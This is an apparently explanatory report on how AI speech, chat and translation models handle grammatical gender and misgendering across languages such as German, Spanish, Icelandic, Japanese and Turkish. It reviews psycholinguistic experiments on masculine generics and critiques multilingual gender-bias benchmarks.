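A speaker's voice gives a voice assistant a possible clue to gender that a text chatbot lacks. In *Voice or Stereotype?*, Liu, Mitra and colleagues (2026) tested how five speech models respond to this clue in English, Spanish and Mandarin. They wrote first-person passages without gendered words, on topics that people associate with men, women or neither. Synthetic male and female voices read every passage aloud, and the models then had to state the speaker's gender in one word.

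The table shows how often each model named a gender that didn't match the voice. The second column covers passages in all three languages where the topic's stereotype matched the voice. The other columns cover passages where the two clashed.

| Model | Match | Clash, English | Clash, Spanish | Clash, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-audio | 2% | 100% | 85% | 83% |
| Gemini 2.5 Live | 0% | 20% | 55% | 50% |
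| GLM-4-Voice | 36% | 55% | 44% | 75% |
| Kimi-Audio | 0% | 0% | 0% | 55% |
| Step-Audio-2 | 3% | 50% | 20% | 20% |

GPT-4o-audio could evidently distinguish the voices, since it was right 98% of the time when voice and topic agreed. When a male voice talked about a topic associated with women, the model followed the topic. Kimi-Audio followed the voice every time in English and Spanish, so Liu and colleagues' results don't support their claim that every model relies on content rather than voice. Each language had only about 20 clips in which voice and topic clashed, so the differences between languages are uncertain. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

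Inferring gender from the speaker's voice would not be reliable either, because some women have deep voices and no voice reveals that the speaker is nonbinary. Liu and colleagues accept this, and their main test is whether a model's answer changes when only the topic changes. The models' answers do change, which is an error whatever the speaker's gender, because a person's gender doesn't depend on what they are talking about.

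Mandarin poses the opposite problem to Hebrew, because the spoken pronoun *tā* means both "he" and "she" but is usually written 他 for "he" and 她 for "she". A model that summarises a Mandarin recording in text must therefore choose a gender that the speakers never expressed.

### Languages with one pronoun for "he" and "she"

The pronouns *o* in Turkish, *hän* in Finnish and *ő* in Hungarian can each refer to a man, a woman or a nonbinary person. Native speakers whom Sitaram and colleagues consulted said that these languages, along with Estonian and Indonesian, were already largely gender-neutral. Sitaram and colleagues also write that Turkish has "no gender distinctions at all", which is true of its grammar but not of its vocabulary.

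Kinship terms are the clearest example. Turkish has *abla* for an older sister and *ağabey* for an older brother, and people also use these words to address acquaintances and strangers. In polite conversation they add *Hanım* to a woman's first name and *Bey* to a man's, so anyone writing a polite letter to a stranger called Deniz, a name for both men and women, has to guess which to use. Hungarian speakers can add *-nő* ("woman") to a noun to show that it refers to a woman. Rescigno and colleagues give the example of *doktornő*, a female doctor.

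First names carry gender in these languages too, so a model can use the right pronoun and still stereotype a person. *Inclusion or Illusion* (2025), an essay on how ChatGPT describes teachers in English and Filipino, found that the model reliably used the neutral Filipino pronoun *siya*, but that its descriptions still contained subtle stereotypes. The essay covers one model and a few types of prompt, so it doesn't show how common the problem is.

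### Japanese, Korean and Thai

Speakers of Japanese, Korean and Thai often leave pronouns out or use a name or title instead. The speakers Sitaram and colleagues consulted said that Korean *geu* ("he") and *geunyeo* ("she") are uncommon in everyday speech, and that Japanese speakers prefer nouns to pronouns. A test that counts wrong third-person pronouns would therefore find few errors in ordinary conversation, even if a model misgendered people in other ways.

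Thai speakers often mark their gender at the end of a sentence, where men conventionally add the polite particle *khrap* and women add *kha*. These particles mark the speaker's gender whatever the sentence is about, and they add no other meaning that a translator could put into English. A chatbot writing in Thai has to choose one or sound abrupt. The polite word for "I" also differs, usually *phom* for men and *dichan* for women.

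Japanese has several words for "I". *Watashi* suits anyone in formal speech, while *boku* and *ore* usually suggest a man or boy, and *atashi* a woman or girl. These associations come from social convention rather than grammatical agreement, so a woman who says *boku* isn't making a grammatical error. But if a model translates a nonbinary character's neutral English "I" as *ore*, most readers will picture a man.

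Some Korean kinship terms depend on the gender of both the speaker and the relative. A woman calls her older brother *oppa*, and a man calls his older brother *hyeong*. For an older sister, a woman says *eonni* and a man says *nuna*. People also use these words for older friends. If a model drafts a message from a woman to an older male friend and writes *hyeong*, it gets the friend's gender right but presents the sender as a man.

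### Translating into gendered languages

The difficulty of translating "I am a nurse" into Italian multiplies when a sentence mentions several people. The Turkish sentence about the tired listener and the doctor has one wording, but a translator must choose among eight in Hebrew. A program that always chooses the masculine gets all three people right only if they all use masculine forms.

Machine translation overuses the masculine in this situation. Rescigno and colleagues found this when two openly available models, mBART and TowerInstruct, translated English into Italian. English "I" and "you", like their Turkish equivalents, don't show gender. The models were also inconsistent. One Italian translation of "you're still dry, you're just being nice" uses the feminine *asciutta* ("dry") and then the masculine *bravo* ("nice") for the same listener.

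Current models do much better when given the genders of the speaker and the listener. *Alexandria* (El Mekki, Magdy and colleagues, 2026) presents 107,000 turns of English dialogue with human translations into the Arabic dialects of 13 countries. Each turn has a label for the two genders, such as "female to male". Models received these labels with the English text, and native speakers who checked translations by six of the models found that the gender was typically correct more than 90% of the time.

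That figure shows that models can produce the right forms, but not that they usually do, because people seldom attach such labels to text they want translated. *Thakaa at AlexandriaX-2026* (2026) describes a system for translating dialogues of this kind, which likewise includes the speaker, the listener and their genders in the prompt. The other 2026 study of Arabic dialects found that most models still default to the masculine without this information. The labels in *Alexandria* also allow only male and female, so the 90% figure doesn't cover nonbinary speakers.

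These errors barely affect the usual automatic scores for translation. El Mekki and colleagues measured how closely translations matched human ones on a scale from 0 to 100. Telling the model Command A the participants' genders raised its score for Egyptian Arabic only from 28.78 to 29.07. This information may have changed few translations, but the score would also rise little if many had been corrected, because a wrong ending is a small part of a sentence.

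Translating through English can also lose information about gender. If a woman writes "I am ready" in Hebrew with the feminine form *mukhana*, Polish has a matching form, *gotowa*. But a program that first translates her sentence into English gets "I am ready", which doesn't mark gender, so it has to guess which Polish form to use.

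## Nouns for people, mixed groups and collectives

A translator who doesn't know a doctor's gender has to choose between the Polish masculine *lekarz* and feminine *lekarka*. For a group of doctors, the traditional choice in Polish and many other languages is the masculine plural, whatever the doctors' genders. Psychologists have tested for decades whether readers understand that plural as including everyone, and the results bear on whether a model that uses it has misgendered anybody.

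### Role nouns and the masculine generic

A role noun, such as "teacher" or "citizen", describes a person by occupation or role. German role nouns usually come in pairs, a masculine like *Lehrer* ("teacher") and a feminine like *Lehrerin*. The editors of the Duden dictionary have a list of about 10,000 nouns with a feminine form of this kind. Müller-Spitzer, Ochs and colleagues (2025) chose the words for their study of newspaper German, *Geschlechtsübergreifende Maskulina im Sprachgebrauch*, from this list.

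In German, *Lehrerin* always refers to a woman. *Lehrer* can mean a male teacher or, as a masculine generic, a teacher of any gender. *A Systematic Review of the Effects of Gender-Fair Language in German* explains that speakers conventionally use the masculine generic when gender is unknown or irrelevant, or when a group includes at least one man. Spanish has the same convention. Ten women who teach are *profesoras*, but if one man joins them, the group is called *profesores*.

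Some linguists see nothing odd in this. *Effects of gender sensitive language in job listings*, a study of German job advertisements, summarises their view that *Bäcker* ("baker") names both a category and one part of it, much as English "lion" can include lionesses or contrast with them. One proposal is to rename grammatical genders "noun classes" so that nobody associates them with men and women. The linguists' view reasonably describes what speakers mean by *Bäcker*, but readers may not understand the word that way.

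### Why *Bürger* is not a collective noun

Sitaram and colleagues describe German as a language "where collective nouns such as Bürger (citizens; also male citizen) are masculine". *Bürger* is an ordinary role noun rather than a collective noun, since it can refer to one person and has a feminine partner, *Bürgerin*. The confusion may come from its form, which is the same in the singular (*der Bürger*, "the citizen") and the plural (*die Bürger*, "the citizens").

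A collective noun is a singular noun that names a group, like "staff". German also has nouns of fixed gender, which keep the same grammatical gender whoever they refer to, like Italian *la persona*. The table shows how these nouns differ from a plural role noun.

| Type | Example | Grammatical gender | Feminine partner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural role noun | *die Bürger* ("the citizens") | masculine | *die Bürgerinnen* |
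| Collective noun | *die Bürgerschaft* ("the citizenry") | feminine | none |
| Collective noun | *das Personal* ("the staff") | neuter | none |
| Noun of fixed gender | *die Person* ("the person") | feminine | none |
| Noun of fixed gender | *der Gast* ("the guest") | masculine | rare (*Gästin*) |

The mislabelling matters in practice because Sitaram and colleagues use "collective" for the remedy as well as the problem. They say that German speakers who want inclusive language favour "collective, gender-neutral nouns". A model told to prefer collective nouns "such as *Bürger*" would write the masculine generic that the instruction was meant to prevent. It should write *Bürgerschaft*, although in Hamburg and Bremen that is also the name of the state parliament.

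Nouns of fixed gender avoid part of the difficulty because they have no feminine counterpart. Bross and Kurz (2023), in *Zur Wahrnehmung des generischen Maskulinums in Erstgliedern von Komposita und maskuliner Epizöna*, tested this with snippets of conversation. In one, a speaker says, "Wait a minute, you said 'employees'. Does that mean there were only men?" The question makes sense if the noun can mean "men only", so participants rated how natural each snippet sounded on a scale from 1 to 7.

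The results suggest that readers take fixed-gender masculine nouns, such as *Gäste* ("guests"), to include everyone more readily than nouns like *Mitarbeiter* ("employees"). The same seems true of role nouns inside longer words, such as *Lehrerzimmer* ("staff room", literally "teachers' room"). But Bross and Kurz point out that their method shows which meanings a word can have, and probably doesn't show whom readers picture. An earlier experiment found that fixed-gender masculine nouns also made readers think of men more.

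### Whom readers think of

Stahlberg, Sczesny and Braun (2001), in *Name your favorite musician*, asked 90 German speakers to name three celebrities in each of four fields: sport, politics, television and music. Participants thought the researchers were testing their knowledge of the media. One group read the request in the masculine generic (*Politiker*, "politicians"), another read both the feminine and masculine forms (*Politikerinnen und Politiker*), and a third read a contraction with a capital I (*PolitikerInnen*). Participants who read either inclusive form named more women, by 0.59 standard deviations, but with so few participants the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 0.14 to 1.04.

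Brohmer, Hofer and colleagues repeated the experiment in twelve samples from Germany, Austria and Switzerland (*Effects of the Generic Masculine and Its Alternatives in Germanophone Countries*, 2024). With the original fields and wordings, the difference was 0.84 standard deviations. On average, participants named 2.5 women out of a possible 12 after the masculine generic, 3.6 after the paired form and 5.5 after the capital I.

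The team also ran a larger version with 2,697 people. It added two fields, actors and writers, as well as a neutral request that used no role noun (such as "three persons in the domain of politics") and the gender star, an asterisk before the feminine ending (*Politiker\*innen*). The table shows the average number of women named, summed across the six fields, out of a possible 18.

| Wording of the request | Named by women | Named by men |
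|---|---|---|
| Masculine generic | 4.8 | 3.0 |
| Neutral | 5.7 | 3.5 |
| Paired form | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Gender star | 7.2 | 4.9 |
| Capital I | 9.3 | 6.9 |

Grammar can't be the only reason participants named few women, because they did so even after the neutral request. They also thought men were more prominent than women in every field except singing. The effect of the masculine generic itself is the gap between the top two rows, which is less than one name in 18. The gaps between the neutral request and the capital I are much larger.

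The small gap also came largely from a minority. In the masculine group, 12% named no women, and most of those who named only men said they had understood the request as asking for men. In the capital I group, 8% named only women, mostly because they had understood the request as asking for women. When Brohmer and colleagues excluded everyone who had named only men or only women, the masculine and neutral requests no longer differed significantly. The gap is still meaningful, because critics of the masculine generic worry about precisely those readers who take *Politiker* to mean "male politicians". But for most participants, mentioning women made more difference than avoiding the masculine.

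*Ladies First or Ladies Last* reports a similar result from 344 people, with differences of 0.71 to 1.12 standard deviations between the masculine and the inclusive forms.

A second kind of experiment measures how easily readers accept women as members of a group. In *Generically intended, but specifically interpreted* (2008), Gygax, Gabriel and colleagues showed people a sentence such as "The spies came out of the meeting room", followed by one that mentioned some of the women or some of the men. Participants decided whether the second sentence was a sensible continuation. In English, stereotypes about the job influenced their answers. In French and German, where the nouns were masculine, participants accepted men more readily even when the job was stereotypically female.

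A plural pronoun that looks feminine can weaken the effect. In German, *sie* means both "they" and "she". *The male bias of a generically-intended masculine pronoun* describes a follow-up in which German readers showed less bias towards men when the second sentence included this pronoun. French readers, whose word for "they" was the masculine *ils*, showed as much bias as before.

Körner, Abraham and colleagues (2022), in *Gender Representations Elicited by the Gender Star Form*, told participants that the masculine nouns referred to everyone, but participants still accepted sentences about men more often and more quickly. After the gender star, participants favoured sentences about women, though somewhat less strongly. The paired form gave the most balanced results.

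German speakers pronounce the star as a glottal stop, a brief catch in the voice like the one in "uh-oh". In *Examining the glottal stop as a mark of gender-inclusive language in German*, Körner, Glim and Rummer (2024) ran two experiments in which 1,188 people heard sentences about groups with no strong stereotype, such as neighbours or pharmacists. Listeners leaned towards men after the masculine form, towards women after the glottal stop, and most strongly towards women after the plain feminine, which in many words differs from the star form only by that catch in the voice. So listeners notice the glottal stop, but it doesn't fully cancel the effect of the feminine ending.

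The star is also meant to include nonbinary people, but there is less evidence on whether it does. Zacharski and Ferstl (2023) showed students a role noun and then a picture of someone whom viewers would read as a man, a woman or nonbinary, and asked whether the picture suited the noun. According to *The Gendered Language (R)Evolution*, the star brought all genders to mind about equally. But in Kurz and De Mulder (2023), *A star is born?*, participants who had to think of names themselves listed more women after the star and very few people who were neither men nor women.

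These results are compatible. Few nonbinary politicians are famous, so it is harder to think of one than to accept a picture of a nonbinary teacher. The picture test also relies on people recognising a nonbinary person by sight, which they often cannot do.

### Objections to the experiments

The linguist Gisela Zifonun argues that the experiments test the wrong sentences. "The spies came out of the meeting room" is about particular people, who must each have a gender. Zifonun regards "The situation of foreigners in Germany is very difficult" as a more typical masculine generic, because it isn't about anyone in particular. Another critic, Meineke, similarly says that masculine generics mainly describe whole classes of people, as in "The Swabian is considered hard-working". A third, Wegener, says that they occur almost only in the plural.

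Müller-Spitzer and colleagues checked these claims by labelling 6,195 uses of 21 nouns for people in press texts from 2006 to 2020. Masculine generics were mostly plural and indefinite ("foreigners" rather than "the foreigners"), but they did not mainly describe whole classes. Zifonun is therefore right that the sentence about the spies is untypical. Müller-Spitzer and colleagues reply that the 2022 study of the gender star also used phrases such as "all", and that the bias towards men remained. The experiment with celebrities is a better reply, because "Name three politicians" is plural and indefinite and doesn't refer to anyone in particular, which is very close to the usage that Zifonun calls typical.

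Results for one noun don't necessarily apply to others. Müller-Spitzer and colleagues found large differences between nouns for prestigious positions, such as "minister", and nouns for roles that anyone can have, such as "citizen" or "pupil". They criticise an earlier article that drew general conclusions about the masculine generic from *Bürger* alone. The same caution applies to using *Bürger* as the standard example of the problem, since it is one of the nouns that readers most easily take as neutral.

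Worldcrunch's *A Cold German Takedown of Gender Inclusive Language* makes the critics' case for a general audience. It reports that readers took even stereotypically male jobs, such as doctor and politician, as gender-neutral 94% of the time, and argues that nobody thinks only of men on reading "60.5 million citizens". This is probably true, but it doesn't contradict the experiments, because a reader can know that *Politiker* includes women and still think of men first.

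Another objection is that men come to mind first in any language, as they did for the Finnish and Turkish readers who chose pictures. This explains why neutral wording helped so little in the celebrity experiment, but not why people who read different German wordings gave different answers.

Some studies have found no effect. *Are Second Person Masculine Generics Easier to Process for Men*, a study of Polish, mentions two of them alongside a longer list of studies that did find one. Brohmer and colleagues acknowledge that an inclusive form may prompt participants to name some women deliberately, because they think they ought to, without changing whom they picture.

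There is strong evidence that the choice of form in German affects whom people think of in the next few seconds. It is less certain how much of the tendency to think of men comes from the masculine generic, though the celebrity experiment suggests that only a small part does.

### When a masculine generic misgenders someone

A noun can make readers think of men without misgendering anyone. For example, a school newsletter might thank *die Lehrer* ("the teachers") when the staff includes women, men and Sasha, who is nonbinary.

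The newsletter hasn't misgendered anybody, because German has an established use of *die Lehrer* for mixed groups and the word doesn't imply that any particular teacher is a man. The masculine generic may still do harm by affecting how people think about women in general, which is a reason to avoid it. Brohmer and colleagues describe a study in which children read the names of typically male jobs in the masculine or in the paired form. After reading the masculine form, they thought women were less likely to succeed in those jobs, and girls were less interested in them.

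If the teachers are all women, however, convention requires *Lehrerinnen*. A model that has information about their gender and still writes *Lehrer* has made a gender mistake.

Small groups are harder, because readers can infer a member's gender from a plural, which they can't do with a staff of sixty. If a Spanish text says that Ana and Sasha are *cansados* ("tired"), the masculine ending implies that at least one of them is a man. Readers will assume from the name that Ana is a woman and conclude that Sasha is a man. If Sasha has asked for neutral endings, it is fair to call this misgendering, even though a grammarian would call the ending generic.

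A noun for one person of unknown gender can misgender someone only if it refers to a real person. A job advertisement for a *Lehrer* doesn't refer to anyone yet, so it can't misgender anyone, though it may put some applicants off. "*Der Lehrer* has phoned" refers to an actual person, and most German readers will take the caller to be a man, because the usual word for a woman is *Lehrerin*. If the caller's gender hasn't been given, a model that writes this has made an assumption about it, and has misgendered the caller if she is a woman. The case is less clear with Polish *lekarz*, which can also refer to a woman.

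A masculine noun isn't generic when it refers to a known nonbinary person. "Sasha ist Lehrer" describes one particular person, so the convention for mixed groups doesn't apply. If the text says that Sasha is nonbinary and gives no further preference, the model should write *Lehrkraft* ("teacher", literally "teaching force"), which is always grammatically feminine but can refer to anyone. If Sasha prefers *Lehrer*, the model should use that.

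The paired form can be worse for Sasha than the masculine generic. *Lehrerinnen und Lehrer* mentions women and men separately, which suggests that the staff includes nobody else. This leaves Sasha out of the thanks, though it doesn't give Sasha a wrong gender. Replacing every masculine plural with a pair improves the text for women but may make it worse for nonbinary people.

### Alternatives and their costs

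According to Körner and colleagues, the paired form is probably the most common alternative in languages with masculine and feminine nouns, and it usually brings women and men to mind equally. But it is long, which is especially tiresome in speech, and it draws attention to gender even when gender is irrelevant.

Neutral nouns are shorter and include everyone. In place of *Studenten*, German writers can use a participle such as *Studierende* ("people who are studying"). For other role nouns, they can use a collective (*das Personal*) or a noun of fixed gender (*die Lehrkraft*). The participle is neutral only in the plural, because in the singular the writer must choose between *der Studierende* and *die Studierende*. A collective can't replace a role noun when the text is about individuals, since one nurse can't be called a *Personal*. Neutral wording may also do little to make readers think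 of women, as in the celebrity experiment.

The gender star combines the masculine and feminine forms in one word, and the star itself stands for other genders. It became popular after 2018, when German law introduced *divers* as a third option for a person's registered gender. In the singular, the article needs a star as well, as in *der\*die Lehrer\*in*. Some nouns also change their vowel in the feminine. *Arzt* ("doctor") becomes *Ärztin*, so the part of *Ärzt\*in* before the star isn't a word.

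Critics say the star makes texts harder to read. Its spoken form, a glottal stop, slightly lowered listeners' ratings of how intelligible short news items were, but it did not affect how learners rated teaching materials. Public dislike is a bigger obstacle. In a representative German survey in 2022, 27% approved of the glottal stop and 69% rejected it.

Spanish speakers who want a neutral form can replace the masculine *-o* and feminine *-a* with *-e*. The change affects every word that agrees with the noun. "The tired children" has three versions:

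- *los niños cansados* (masculine)
- *las niñas cansadas* (feminine)
- *les niñes cansades* (neutral)

The version with *-e* is easy to pronounce, unlike the written forms *niñ@s* and *niñxs*. It also gives a nonbinary person a singular word, *niñe*. But a writer has to change the ending consistently across whole sentences, and many readers will find the form strange or political.

French writers often shorten a pair of masculine and feminine nouns with a raised dot called a midpoint, so *musicien·ne·s* ("musicians") stands for *musiciens et musiciennes*. This saves space, but readers normally have to expand it when reading aloud. In the experiments that Körner and colleagues review, French midpoints and the German star and capital I all made readers think of women more than the masculine generic did, and often made them think more of women than of men.

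The neutral French pronoun *iel*, which combines *il* ("he") and *elle* ("she"), has the same agreement problem, because the writer still has to choose an ending for the participle in "came back". Jäggi and colleagues describe two solutions. One is *revenu·e*, or *revenu·e·x* if the person is nonbinary. The other is to use new endings that are the same for everyone, such as *revenuz*. In one study, 71% of participants already knew *iel*, but they rated a text that used it as less comprehensible than one that repeated the person's name. Some nonbinary people who speak both French and English switch to English to talk about themselves.

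Swedish speakers had an easier task, because they could add the pronoun *hen* without changing other words. Jäggi and colleagues describe an experiment in which people read about a job applicant and then chose a photograph. They favoured photographs of men when the text said "the applicant", but not when it used *hen* or a pair of pronouns. Readers slow down slightly on the words after *hen* but still understand the text.

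In another Swedish study, 28% of the people who read *hen* said it could refer to a woman, a man or a nonbinary person, while 32% mentioned only women and men. The data come from before the Swedish Academy accepted the word, so they may understate how many Swedes now understand it to include nonbinary people.

### Language authorities and bans

Sitaram and colleagues list three official bodies that discourage new gender-neutral forms: the Royal Spanish Academy in 2018, Quebec's language office in 2021 and the Council for German Orthography in 2023. The three have different reasons.

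The Spanish academy regards the new endings as unnecessary because, in its view, the masculine plural already includes women. This is a claim about what the form means and doesn't address whom readers think of when they see it. It also doesn't help a nonbinary person who needs a singular adjective.

The German council decides the spelling rules that schools and public authorities follow, and has declined to add the star to them. The star is therefore non-standard, but not forbidden. In 2016 the council said something similar about the capital I, that it departed from the norm but wasn't wrong. The native speakers whom Sitaram and colleagues surveyed disagreed about the star partly because it is non-standard.

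Quebec's office has promoted feminine job titles for decades and recommends full pairs and neutral nouns. It objects to contractions and newly invented words, but it is much closer to supporters of inclusive language than the Spanish academy is.

Authorities elsewhere have been more welcoming. The Dutch Language Union recognised several gender-neutral pronouns in 2022, and the Swedish Academy had already recognised *hen*. But Dutch and Swedish writers don't have to change adjectives to match a person's gender. As of 2025, Jäggi and colleagues knew of no official authority that had proposed a neutral pronoun for a language like French or German, where adjectives do have to change.

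A ban goes further than leaving a form out of the rules. In 2024 Bavaria prohibited the gender star and similar spellings in its public institutions, including schools and universities, and Lower Austria has also introduced restrictions. Brohmer and colleagues note that many such regulations recommend paired or neutral forms instead. These regulations don't bind private writers or chatbot developers, but they matter when a model drafts letters for a Bavarian school.

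Supporters of the star reply that these rules favour the less effective forms. In the celebrity experiment, the capital I and the star brought more women to mind than the forms that the governments recommend. In the experiment with continuations, however, the paired form gave the most balanced results, and the star biased readers towards women. A government that cares only about including women and men equally can therefore defend its preference for pairs.

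The supporters' stronger argument is that the ban disadvantages nonbinary people most, because the star acknowledges them and the paired form doesn't. The size of the disadvantage depends on the noun. A Bavarian official can call Sasha a *Lehrkraft* without breaking any rule. German has no equally common neutral noun for a doctor, so if Sasha were one, the official would have to rephrase the sentence, for instance by writing that Sasha is *ärztlich tätig* ("working in medicine").

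## Testing for misgendering across languages

The English sentence "The vet said that ___ doesn't work at weekends" makes a good test item because only the missing pronoun depends on the vet's gender. A German translation has to call the vet *der Tierarzt* or *die Tierärztin*, and the noun reveals the expected pronoun. In Turkish, the only pronoun that fits is *o*, which doesn't mark gender. A translated test can therefore measure something different from the original or fail to measure anything.

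*Is She Even Relevant?* (Klein, Manna and Vanmassenhove, 2026) describes earlier attempts to move tests between languages. One such test, CrowS-Pairs, is an American collection of stereotyped sentences, each paired with a less stereotyped version. When Fort and colleagues translated it into seven more languages in 2024, some stereotypes had no equivalent. In languages with grammatical gender, it was also hard to write two sentences that differed in only one respect. In Dutch, *zij* means both "she" and "they", so a program that looks for feminine pronouns will also find references to groups.

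### A test written for German

*GRUFF* is a German counterpart to RUFF, the English test that mentions a second person before asking for the first person's pronoun. The German test covers four ways of referring to someone, two of them gender-neutral. In each, the article, noun and pronoun have to match:

| Article and noun ("the vet") | "he/she/they" | "to him/her/them" |
|---|---|---|
| *der Tierarzt* | *er* | *ihm* |
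| *die Tierärztin* | *sie* | *ihr* |
| *de Tierarzte* | *en* | *em* |
| *dier Tierarzt\*in* | *xier* | *xiem* |

The researchers needed 240 sentences with a gap, one for each of 60 occupations in each of the four German cases. They translated only 111 from English and wrote the other 129 themselves, because many translations sounded unnatural or no longer tested the right thing. Possessives were the hardest. English "his" depends only on the owner, but the German word also changes with the thing owned, as in *seine Tasche* ("his bag") and *sein Hut* ("his hat"), so the researchers used only feminine nouns for the things owned. Three people then filled the gaps in 600 finished items without error.

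Seven models chose among the four German pronouns by probability. They almost always put *er* after a masculine noun and *sie* after a feminine one, even when no earlier sentence had used the pronoun, but they almost never chose *en* or *xier* without such a sentence. As in English, accuracy fell sharply once the text mentioned another person. Depending on the model and the number of extra sentences, 57% to 95% of the errors repeated that other person's pronoun.

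Averaged over all items with an introduction, accuracy was 67% for *er*, 63% for *sie*, 67% for *xier* and 23% for *en*. The first three didn't differ significantly, although *xier* varied widely between settings. In RUFF, models did better on "he" than on "she". The researchers suggest that German nouns reduce this gap by repeating the information about gender. Models still showed some stereotypes, leaning towards masculine pronouns for hairdressers and feminine ones for cashiers and stockbrokers, even against the gender of the noun. These leanings differed from case to case and from model to model.

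The near-perfect scores for *er* and *sie* show that the models can apply German grammar. They are weak evidence that the models use the pronouns a person goes by, because the noun and the pronoun always match in this test. A harder item would describe Sasha, who goes by *xier*, with the feminine noun *Lehrkraft* ("teacher"). A model that only follows grammar would write *sie* and misgender Sasha. The results may also not apply to current chatbots, since none of the seven models was a reasoning model and the test measured probabilities, not generated text.

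### Pairs of sentences that Icelandic doesn't have

Many multilingual tests use pairs of sentences that differ only in gender. *Watching the Watchers* (2024) applied this design to quality estimation, which is software that scores a translation without a human translation to compare it with. The researchers took English sentences that leave a person's gender open, scored a feminine and a masculine translation of each, and divided one score by the other:

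ratio = score of the feminine translation / score of the masculine translation

The ratio should be 1, because the two translations are equally good. But the software tended to score masculine translations higher, and it penalised gender-neutral ones. Developers who use such scores to choose between models may therefore choose the one that refers to more people as men.

In 2025 Filandrianos and colleagues published a larger test of this kind, GAMBIT+, covering 11 languages with grammatical gender. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) argues that the design doesn't work for one of them, Icelandic. Icelandic has three genders, but it rarely has separate nouns for men and women in the same job. In an earlier study of 394 Icelandic words for occupations, 381 were masculine, eight feminine and five neuter. Speakers generally use the masculine noun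 for people of any gender.

Italian has *il professore* and *la professoressa*, but Icelandic has only one word for "professor". The GAMBIT+ example therefore distinguishes the two versions by adding *Herra* ("Mr.") or *Frú* ("Mrs."), titles that Icelanders hardly ever use. In other pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model that produced the translations, made up feminine nouns. For the operator of a nuclear power station, it invented an Icelandic word, used it in both versions, and wrote "(fem.)" after one of them. A lower quality score for that version may be due to the brackets or to the nonexistent word, so it isn't evidence of bias against women.

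Filandrianos and colleagues checked the translations with a newer model from the same family, which passed 86.75% of the Icelandic pairs, the lowest share of any language. Ingimundarson and colleagues believe the Icelandic translations are worse than this figure suggests. They don't count the faulty pairs, so how far the Icelandic results are wrong is unclear. Their criticism doesn't affect the results for Italian or Serbian.

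An Icelandic test is still possible, but it would have to check adjectives and pronouns. These usually take the masculine to agree with the masculine noun, but a writer can use feminine forms to show that the person is a woman, or neuter forms for a nonbinary person. Native speakers would need to write the sentences. Ingimundarson and colleagues checked samples from 12 general Icelandic tests. They found no severely flawed items in the sample from a test that people had translated and adapted, and no valid items in the sample from one machine-translated test.

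### When a score counts grammar as gender

Grammatical gender can also corrupt a score when every sentence is natural. Suppose a model translates ten sentences about job candidates into Spanish, and nothing in the English indicates anyone's gender. It writes *la persona candidata* ("the candidate", literally "the candidate person") six times and *el candidato* four times. The test scores bias as

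(masculine phrases − feminine phrases) / all phrases

so that 0 means balance and a positive score means a lean towards men. The result depends on what counts as feminine:

| Way of counting | Masculine | Feminine | Neutral | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By grammar | 4 | 6 | 0 | −0.2 |
| By what the words convey about the person | 4 | 0 | 6 | +0.4 |

The model treated four candidates as men and left the gender of the other six unspecified, but the score based on grammatical gender indicates a slight bias towards women. If the model wrote *la persona candidata* all ten times, it would leave every candidate's gender unspecified, yet the score would fall to −1, which indicates the strongest possible bias towards women.

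An influential older test can mistake a noun's grammatical gender for the gender of the person it describes. *Evaluating Gender Bias in Machine Translation* (Stanovsky, Smith and Zettlemoyer, 2019) had systems translate 3,888 English sentences about people in various occupations. A program then found the translated noun for the person and determined its gender from its grammar. This works when the choice is between *el doctor* and *la doctora*, but the program would record *la persona* as feminine even when the person is a man, and in Icelandic it would record nearly every professional woman as masculine. This flaw matters more now that developers can ask models for neutral wording.

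Word forms can also distort tests of a model's associations. Klein and colleagues describe 2020 research on German by Bartl and colleagues. It found that feminine job titles, such as those ending in *-in*, were more strongly associated with words for women in every occupation, including those with equal numbers of men and women. The score mostly reflected the ending, which marks the person as a woman, so it revealed little about stereotypes.

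A similar question arises in Klein and colleagues' own study of Dutch. They trained a small model and examined how it represented job titles in sentences such as *Zij is een loodgieter* ("She is a plumber"). The model often kept representing the plumber as male despite *zij*. That could reflect a stereotype about plumbers, but *loodgieter* is also a historically masculine form, and the model tended to represent such forms as male in general.

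Xiao and Li (2026), in *Estimating Grammatical Gender Directions in Contextual Embeddings under Controlled and Natural Contexts*, try to separate the two influences mathematically. A model represents each word as a vector, which is a long list of numbers. They collected about 6,000 Spanish and 6,000 French nouns for things, such as *luna* ("moon", feminine) and *sol* ("sun", masculine). Since things have no gender identity, the average difference between masculine and feminine nouns should mostly reflect grammar:

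*g* = average vector of masculine nouns − average vector of feminine nouns

After scaling *g* to length 1, they subtract its share from the vector *v* of any other word:

*v*′ = *v* − (*v* · *g*) *g*

If this works, the model's vectors for nouns that name things are no longer masculine or feminine, while those for *actor* and *actriz* ("actress") remain distinguishable. Simple averages worked better than two more elaborate ways of finding *g*. Nouns in plain, uniform sentences gave a cleaner result than nouns in Wikipedia sentences, where "moon" appears alongside poetry. The method requires access to a model's internal vectors, so it can't correct a score based only on a chatbot's text.

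For text, the remedy is to label words by hand under clear rules. In their guidelines for English-to-Italian translation, Rescigno and colleagues label only words that refer to people. They don't label an adjective that has the same form for every gender, such as *sensibili* ("sensitive"), even when it describes women. They don't count a first name in the English text as evidence of gender unless it belongs to a well-known person whose gender other sources confirm.

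### What two translation tests can detect

*MiTTenS* (Robinson, Kudugunta and colleagues, 2024) presents 3,632 passages for testing translation between English and 26 other languages, including Lingala, Oromo and Assamese, for which few tests exist. The source passage always makes the person's gender clear, so any wrong gendered form in the translation is a mistake. A program can find mistakes in translations into English by checking the pronouns, because each passage marks only one person's gender. Translations out of English need human checkers.

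Some test passages target particular weaknesses in translation. A Spanish text can begin *Vino de inmediato* ("came at once") and indicate only at the end that the person is *una buena bibliotecaria*, a good (female) librarian. An English translation has to start with "she", so the program must read ahead to choose the pronoun. Other passages come from languages like Finnish, where the pronoun has no gender but a noun such as *äiti* ("mother") indicates the person's gender. An error in translating these passages might read "Sarah is my aunt. I really like his jokes."

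In December 2023 seven systems got 93% to 99% of the translations into English right, and all did worse when the correct pronoun was "she". Each system also did much worse on some combinations of language, gender and type of passage. GPT-4 scored 99.1% overall but 66.7% on its worst combination. The 66.7% figure needs caution because it may be based on very few passages. The other six systems' worst scores were all whole numbers of sevenths, such as 71.4% or 42.9%, which suggests groups of only seven passages. A single error in a group that small lowers the score by 14 percentage points.

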